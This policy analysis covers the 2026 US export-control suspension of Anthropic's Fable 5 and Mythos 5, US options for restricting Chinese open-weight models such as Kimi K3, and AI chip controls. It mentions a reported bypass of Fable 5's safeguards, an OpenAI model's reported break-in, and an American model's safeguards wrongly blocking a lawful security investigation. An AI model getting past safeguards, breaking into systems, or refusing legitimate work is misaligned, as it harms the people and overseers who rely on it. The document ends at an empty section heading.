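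Advanced cybersecurity skills can move from a company's data centres to downloadable files within months. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of such skills. For the first few months, a government could have cut off access to that model with an order to one company, much as the US government did with two later Anthropic models in June. By late September, people could download GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that such models "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but Epoch's scores support its claim.

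From then on, controlling those skills meant reaching every host of GLM-5.3, including everyone with their own servers, and nobody could do that. If Epoch's estimate of a one-year lag still holds, a model on a home computer will match Mythos Preview by about the spring of 2027. Matching it at cyberattacks may take longer, because they involve many steps and a great deal of text. Once home computers can run models that capable, a rule on hosts could restrict only newer and stronger models.

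## What happened when a government restricted a hosted model?

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were hosted models, so the US government needed only one letter to restrict them in June 2026. Both models went offline worldwide within hours. The government lifted the restriction eighteen days later, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of computer systems.

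Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The requirement applied until further notice, and the letter explained how to apply for a licence, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night but kept older models, such as Opus 4.8, available.

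Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic restored it on 1 July, the day after the government withdrew all the controls.

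### How a letter can require a licence

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that American companies send abroad. Companies usually find out whether they need a licence by checking a published list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bypass the list by privately informing one company, in an *"is informed" letter*, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation.

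Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The Anthropic letter was far broader because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

The government cited two powers. One lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the law firm found no precedent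 for using that worry to restrict everyone, whatever their country or purpose.

The order applied inside the United States because of the *deemed export* rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing a controlled design to an Indian engineer in a California office counts as an export to India. Permanent residents are exempt.

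### Was anything exported?

Someone abroad who uses a hosted model receives only its answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers three things the government might claim to control: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive them, however, so a control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees at Anthropic. (A rule that did cover exports of weights had been dropped by the Trump administration in 2025.)

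The case for controlling the models' answers is stronger, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. Working attack code might qualify. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the models and did not mention individual answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

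That leaves access, but in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have this power. The bill isn't conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove a doubt, but together with the three opinions it makes the government's position look weak.

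The government's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation, which might make access nearly as good as possession. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also work backwards from a program's object code to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. Distillation is probably much easier than such reverse engineering, so the worry is reasonable. But the argument is still hard to reconcile with BIS's 2016 statement that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

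Some export lawyers were more sympathetic. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

A lawsuit challenged the order but ended without settling whether it was valid. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped its suit once the models were available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

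### Why Americans lost access too

The order still allowed Anthropic to serve American citizens, but the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough location, which was little help because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

Business customers were harder still because many of them connect their own software to a model through an *API*, a channel that lets one program send requests to another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that an order like this one can extend to internal tools and automated agents that pass requests along. A manager in Ohio and an engineer in Bangalore might reach Fable 5 through the same company account. Reddie's (2026) *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* suggests that shutting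 everyone out may also have served a political purpose. Even so, Anthropic faced possible criminal charges and had good reason not to guess who was using its models.

Lutnick's second letter avoided the problem by exempting listed organisations and their foreign employees. A list works for a hundred or so vetted institutions, but it would not work for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

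The first letter also shut out Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein worries that the rule could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make a broader, less convincing argument in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and that a ban like this locks most of them out of their own models. This overstates the effect, since many foreign-born employees are citizens or permanent residents.

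### How dangerous was the flaw?

David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, said publicly that a trusted partner had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, according to Rozenshtein's summary. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused. The report also made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5, according to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026).

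Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes nearly all of this. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

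Anthropic's later tests support its view of the flaw. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a great deal at stake. But it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department itself, found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

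If those results are right, the order removed very little dangerous capability from the world, because the other models remained available. Officials may still have acted reasonably on 12 June. They couldn't rule out a later, wider bypass, and they could reverse a shutdown, as the nuclear regulator could at Peach Bottom.

An earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic makes their motives harder to judge. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, could not tell whether the later order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. Peter Girnus,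 a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising its product as something close to a munition.

### What Anthropic agreed to

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate. Anthropic gave more detail in its post of 30 June, reporting that it had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

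Anthropic made four further commitments:

- It would give government evaluators early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would quickly report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

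It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating bypasses. The criteria are how much capability a bypass adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find.

Some of this was a continuation of testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The commitments are voluntary, but Lutnick can still press for them. In the same letter, he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

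The order may also have made other companies more compliant. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, after a request from the administration.

### A complete shutdown with poor aim

The order cut off access far more effectively than the encryption controls of the 1990s or the measures in any of the file-sharing cases. Even customers who had been using Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft had no copies to fall back on.

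But the order, which was aimed at foreigners, also cut off Americans. It took Mythos 5 away from organisations that Anthropic had chosen because they defend computer systems, even though the reported bypass concerned Fable 5. Axios reports that this loss hampered the cyber capabilities of American allies.

The procedure was worse. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo sent with three colleagues from both parties, mostly lists what the department had not explained: what evidence it had, who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether it had tested other companies' models to the same standard. Liccardo's group also asked whether the department had followed the public-notice procedure attached to its power over emerging technologies. The order had no end date, and the government did not have to justify it to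 a judge first, so the order lacked the main safeguards that the Supreme Court requires of film censors.

The restriction also didn't last. Even a permanent one would only have delayed the spread of comparable hacking skills, since open-weight models were about four to seven months behind. Anthropic still faces uncertainty, and its prospectus warns investors that similar government actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

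### Did users move to other models?

The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked each developer's weekly share of the tokens users sent through OpenRouter.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
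| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The analysis concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. The timing suggests another explanation. In the three days after the shutdown, Z.ai's existing model, GLM-5.1, handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, less than its usual 63 billion or so. Its traffic jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. A strong new model at a tenth of Fable 5's price would have attracted customers anyway. (The zeros in the table can't be quite right either, because 63 billion tokens a day comes to nearly 2 per cent of the first week's total.)

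Anthropic's loss was also small. Its share of OpenRouter's traffic was lower at the end of June, but total traffic had grown during the month from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens a week. Anthropic's weekly traffic was therefore about 5.6 trillion tokens, up from roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. OpenRouter carries only 1 to 2 per cent of the world's language-model traffic and attracts people who favour open models, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). Its users can also switch models more easily than most.

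Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a burst of releases from foreign competitors in the days after the shutdown, including GLM-5.2 and an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government that was built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see these announcements as responses to the order and expect a lasting loss of trust in American AI. But competitive models take more than a few days to develop, so the order more likely influenced the timing and advertising than the decision to build.

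Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Customers who had built products around a model for a year would have had much more trouble replacing it, and a stronger reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve afterwards.

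## What can be restricted once a model's weights are public?

Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 had no copy of the model to fall back on, but users of Kimi K3 could soon download theirs. Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July, at first offering it only through its own platform, and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, US officials argued about how to restrict it. They had no direct power over Moonshot, so most of their options involved the American companies that help people find, run or pay for its models.

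### Eleven days in July

Many of the options for restricting Chinese models were a year old. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered four measures in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. Officials returned to the idea because Moonshot's K3 was cheap and performed nearly as well as the best American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that stole American technology through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot denied stealing technology this way. Officials also discussed banning American cloud companies from dealing with Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes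 back contemplated White House bans*.

| Measure | Intended effect | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist | Require a licence to export American goods, software or technology to the developer | Considered in 2025 and again in July 2026; no listing over K3 by mid-October |
| Sanctions | Bar Americans from doing business with the developer | Threatened in July 2026, then shelved |
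| Ban on cloud dealings | Stop American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models | Discussed in July 2026, then shelved |
| Conditions on hosting | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | Dropped in 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | Use the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers against Chinese open models | Drafted and dropped in 2025 |
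| Security advisory | Warn companies about Chinese AI developers | Dropped in 2025 |
| Disclosure | Make companies say publicly that they use Chinese models | Still under discussion in November 2026 |

The case for an emergency was weak. On 23 July, British and American government evaluators published a joint test in which K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. In public, officials complained mainly about intellectual property.

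Industry replied the next day with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia hosts. It argued that open weights encourage competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. The signatories accepted that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions of a released model, but they opposed prohibition. An early copy carries 25 names, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that the list grew to 77, including Google and OpenAI. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that nearly 200 startups sent a separate letter, and that one founder predicted a ban would instantly put hundreds of companies out of business. Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the companies that run open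 models.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry them out. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he wrote, an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence took years. Anthropic's opposition to a ban is somewhat credible because it would gain from a ban on cheap competitors, although the chip controls and action against distillation would hamper the same competitors.

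The administration backed off. Its framework for testing new models, which it agreed with developers in early August and did not plan to publish, expressly excludes released open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had blacklisted no Chinese company over the affair by mid-October. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that a month later officials were considering compulsory disclosure because it might discourage companies from using Chinese models while avoiding new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. The only firm prohibition, in a defence law of December 2025, was narrower. It bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using Chinese AI systems, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA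 Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

Politics explains this outcome at least as well as technical difficulty does. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The government never tried most of these measures on K3, so we can only infer their effects.

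### Taking the files off a hub

Moonshot published K3 on Hugging Face, an American company. An order could require Hugging Face to delete Moonshot's page, refuse new uploads of the model and search for copies under other names. Hugging Face signed the July letter, but it would almost certainly comply because it has staff and customers in the United States.

A user could then turn to ModelScope, a Chinese hub that Alibaba runs, or to BitTorrent. American internet providers don't have to block foreign sites, so the user wouldn't need a VPN. An order issued before 27 July might have kept K3 off Hugging Face, but Moonshot could have published it in China the same day.

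Hugging Face could easily find exact copies by comparing the checksum of every upload against a list, because identical files have the same checksum whatever their names. But changing a single weight changes the checksum, so fine-tuning the model or converting it to another number format would defeat this test.

A better test would look at the model's structure. Very few models have 2.8 trillion weights or 896 experts in a layer, so a fine-tuned K3 would be easy to recognize even if it were renamed. A small model distilled from K3 would have neither feature. The hub would have to rely on the uploader to say where it came from, or compare its answers with K3's, and any similarities might be coincidental.

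### Four models that hubs or developers withdrew

Developers and hubs have withdrawn models before, though none of these four cases involved a government order.

- **GPT-4chan:** In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber, trained a model on posts from an abusive message board. Hugging Face disabled downloads after researchers objected. Copies remained available from the Internet Archive.
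- **LLaMA:** In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers. Someone posted a BitTorrent link about a week later. Meta had GitHub remove a program for downloading the files, but the torrent kept circulating and developers built many other models on the leaked weights.
- **WizardLM-2:** A Microsoft team published this model in April 2024 and withdrew it almost at once because it had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied it, and they put it back on Hugging Face.
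- **Stable Diffusion 1.5:** Runway, the company that had published this popular image model, deleted its Hugging Face page in August 2024. Users put up a replacement under a nearly identical address.

In all four cases, anyone who looked could still get the model after it was removed. But a legal ban would probably be more effective than these cases suggest. WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion remained available on Hugging Face, where an order could have required their removal. Both models' licences allowed people to share copies, and nobody who did so risked a fine. K3 is also much bigger than any of these models, so fewer volunteers will keep a copy, though a handful would be enough to keep it available.

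These cases also provide little evidence of how removal affects use. Nobody appears to have measured how many people gave up on a model when its main page disappeared, as economists did for pirate sites. A developer whose software automatically downloads a model from one address will at least notice the interruption, and a cautious company may prefer not to replace the model with a stranger's copy.

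### Ordering hosts to stop serving it

*Inference providers*, the companies that run K3 for paying customers, are a better target than hubs because most users can't run the model themselves. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* identifies the Commerce Department's Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) program as a possible way to restrict these companies. The program can block technology transactions with companies under a foreign adversary's control. An order could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or from sending customers' requests to servers in China.

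In June 2024 the department used the program to ban the antivirus software of one Russian company, Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it used the program to ban a whole category, connected-car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

An order naming one model would soon be out of date, since Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after K3. An order naming Moonshot would cover both models but might miss products that other companies build from its weights. The coding tool Cursor, for example, had an agent based on one of Moonshot's Kimi models, which Senator Tom Cotton complained about in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (2026). A rule covering Chinese models as a category could include these products, but the Commerce Department would have to decide how much further training makes a Chinese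 model American.

The licence for Moonshot's K3 makes an ICTS order easier to defend because it requires all but the smallest hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot. In the past, a host could download a model and sell its answers without contacting the developer, so it was debatable whether a "transaction" with a Chinese company had taken place. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that the agreement would bring hosts more clearly within both the ICTS program and sanctions law.

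Amazon, Microsoft and other large hosts would obey such an order. The hosting conditions that officials dropped in 2025 might have had much the same effect without a ban. No company can guarantee that trillions of weights contain no *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, so most hosts' lawyers would probably advise them to drop the model rather than accept unlimited liability. Customers could still send requests to Moonshot or to a host in another country, but American businesses would have to explain this to their own lawyers and auditors.

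### Asking clouds what their customers run

Anyone can also rent bare machines and load the weights themselves. An order could require cloud companies to forbid this in their contracts, ask customers who rent enough chips to run K3 which model they plan to run, and close the accounts of those who break the rule.

Cloud companies would comply, but they would have trouble checking customers' answers. Many customers rent 16 chips for other reasons. A cloud company may notice a download as large as K3's, but businesses pay for cloud machines partly because they expect the company not to inspect their data. A customer who lied about the model might go unnoticed unless a tip or an investigation gave the company a reason to look.

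The government has already given cloud providers related duties. A November 2026 rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre also needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. That rule depends on who the customer is, which the data centre can establish from company records, whereas a ban on K3 would depend on what the customer is running.

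A determined company could instead host K3 through a foreign subsidiary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that the company would still face identity checks at cloud providers and American export controls that apply abroad. Both obstacles matter less to a company that already owns its chips.

### Removing the code that runs it

K3's weights are useless without software to run them, such as vLLM, whose developers share its code on GitHub. An order could require GitHub, which Microsoft owns, to delete the vLLM code written for K3.

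In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of cryptocurrency payments. GitHub responded by removing the project's code and suspending some contributors' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptography professor, soon reposted the code on GitHub. The following month the Treasury clarified that Americans could lawfully copy and publish the code, and GitHub restored the original. GitHub had been more cautious than the law required, but people could still get the code.

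Removing K3's code from repositories would be even less useful, and is probably the worst way for a government to start restricting the model. The code is tiny compared with the weights, thousands of programmers have copies of vLLM, and a competent engineer could rewrite the missing parts from a published description of the model. Human-readable code also has a better claim to First Amendment protection than weights do.

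### Blacklisting the developer

*Axios* reported that adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List would effectively bar Americans from accessing their models without a licence. This is doubtful, because the list restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they download from it.

The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, but Americans went on using its models. In July 2026 Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI model, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Hugging Face had first tried an American closed model, whose safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it.

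A listing could still hurt Moonshot by making it harder to buy American chips and software for its next model. It might also frighten American companies out of using its models, even where the law allowed it. Neither effect would remove K3 from machines that already had it.

Sanctions are stronger because they forbid dealings in both directions. If Moonshot were sanctioned, it could not lawfully sign hosting agreements with American companies or take their money. Sanctions might not cover free downloads, however. Peter Harrell, an export-control expert and former Biden administration official whom *Interconnected* cites, suggests courts might treat a download as an exempt transfer of information. The main sanctions statute denies the president power over the import or export of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions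 on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok.

### Would a ban stop only the law-abiding?

The journalist Tony Peng argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes banning open models as a class but wants the government to ban those that fail a safety test. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he quotes Peng's argument and rejects it, replying that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on a cloud like Amazon's, and that American law reaches both.

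MacCarthy is wrong about the files. People can get them from a foreign hub, a torrent or someone else's drive, and all four withdrawn models remained available in similar ways. Searching American hubs for renamed copies would get many of them taken down but would not affect copies elsewhere.

His argument is stronger when it comes to running the model. Peng's figure of "minutes" is too short for K3, which takes hours to download even on a fast connection and then needs chips that few criminals own. A criminal who rents those chips from an American cloud leaves payment records and risks losing the account halfway through an attack. He could use a foreign cloud or a stolen account instead, but either would add cost, delay or risk.

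This advantage is smaller for smaller models. Someone can run a small derivative of K3 on a home computer without using a cloud company. Peng's argument is largely right for models of that size, at least for people willing to break the law. MacCarthy's comparison with child sexual abuse images doesn't show that a ban would work here, because the law punishes people for possessing those images, while none of the measures officials discussed in July would have made it a crime to keep a copy of K3.

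MacCarthy expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would no longer want them. Peng would say this stops only lawful users. They largely agree about who would obey a ban but disagree about whether it would still be worth having. The answer depends on the danger. Ordinary businesses can cause harm by accident if a model writes insecure code or its agents get into other companies' systems, and a ban that only those businesses obey would prevent much of that harm. Such a ban would do very little to stop a terrorist from making a virus, as Amodei argues.

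A ban could even help attackers. Hugging Face had an urgent and lawful need when it turned to GLM-5.2, and it would have obeyed a ban. A rule could exempt security work, but a company in the middle of a break-in has little time to apply for an exemption.

### Why export law fits a Chinese model badly

Joe Khawam, who advised the State Department on sanctions and export controls for more than a decade, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The K3 episode supports his argument, because a licence requirement on the model itself, the most familiar use of export law, would have accomplished almost nothing.

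Mayer Brown explains that the power over military-intelligence risks that the government used against Anthropic covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items "subject to" the export regulations. Fable 5 was an American model, so the government could at least argue that foreigners' access to it was an export, but K3 was already abroad. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes the proposal to restrict what Americans take from China as a puzzling idea of "export controls on imports".

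Hugging Face sends K3 from the United States to users in other countries, which is an export in the everyday sense, but export regulations generally exclude technology that anyone can obtain freely. The Biden administration's short-lived January 2025 control on model weights covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Even if the government removed the exclusion, it would only stop an American website from giving foreigners a Chinese file that they could download from China.

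The government could also make a more ambitious argument, based on the rule that forbids people to use a controlled item when they know someone has broken export law in connection with it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, even outside China, could break this rule. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that Moonshot obtained restricted American chips, so officials might try to extend the rule to weights produced with those chips. They would first have to persuade a court that freely published Chinese weights are a controlled item, which seems unlikely.

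Export law has more force over the chips and data centres that Chinese developers need for their next model than over K3. Washington can restrict K3 largely only where American companies are involved. MacCarthy accepts this limit and proposes cooperating with China on specific dangers that both countries face, such as biological weapons. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model, foreign or domestic, had to pass a safety test before entering the American market. China already requires approval before companies offer a model to the Chinese public.

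That leverage depends on what the developer wants from Americans. Moonshot wants fees from American hosts, and the US government could block those payments. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially without paying or signing a contract. A developer that asks for nothing in return has much less to lose from exclusion.

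## Can controls on computing power stop a model before it exists?

A Chinese developer that has no use for American hosts may still want American chips. Moonshot could train Kimi K3 only because it had enough computing power, so a government that wants to prevent a model from being created has to act before training starts. The United States has been trying to limit China's supply of AI chips since October 2022.

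### Why chips are easier to control than files

AI chips cannot be copied the way software can, and training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them. It also takes buildings, cooling and as much electricity as a town uses. Neighbours tend to notice such sites and sometimes oppose them.

Few companies can supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. American export law also covers many chips made abroad, because their manufacturers use American technology. Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

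Chips are still much easier to smuggle than reactors. A single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars and fit in a suitcase, and a server with eight of them looks like any other server on a customs form.

### Four years of changing rules

The controls of October 2022 covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the controls assumed AI capability came from powerful processors and the ability to link many of them. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these, called H800s.

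In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the connection test, which brought the H800 under export controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less processing power. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

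The Biden administration had meanwhile tried to control sales of advanced chips to every country. Its January 2025 "diffusion" rule set a worldwide licence requirement for them, as Perkins Coie describes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse a licence for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The Bureau now reviews applications case by case if the chip's "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. The performance score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits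 in each value it works on. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832. Nvidia's newer Blackwell-generation chip, the B200, scores about 36,000.

The rule also bars an exporter from sending China more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and it requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

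By 11 May the government had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. But in July Kessler told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, although it had permission.

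The government tightened the rules again that month, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed. American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, over possible diversion of chips to China. Within days of the resignation, the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule on foreign data centres, using a procedure that let it skip the usual advance consultation, Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A hurried rule can control chips better than it can control a published model, because it applies to every chip that has not yet shipped.

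Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but had not yet passed this one.

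### How many chips reached China illegally

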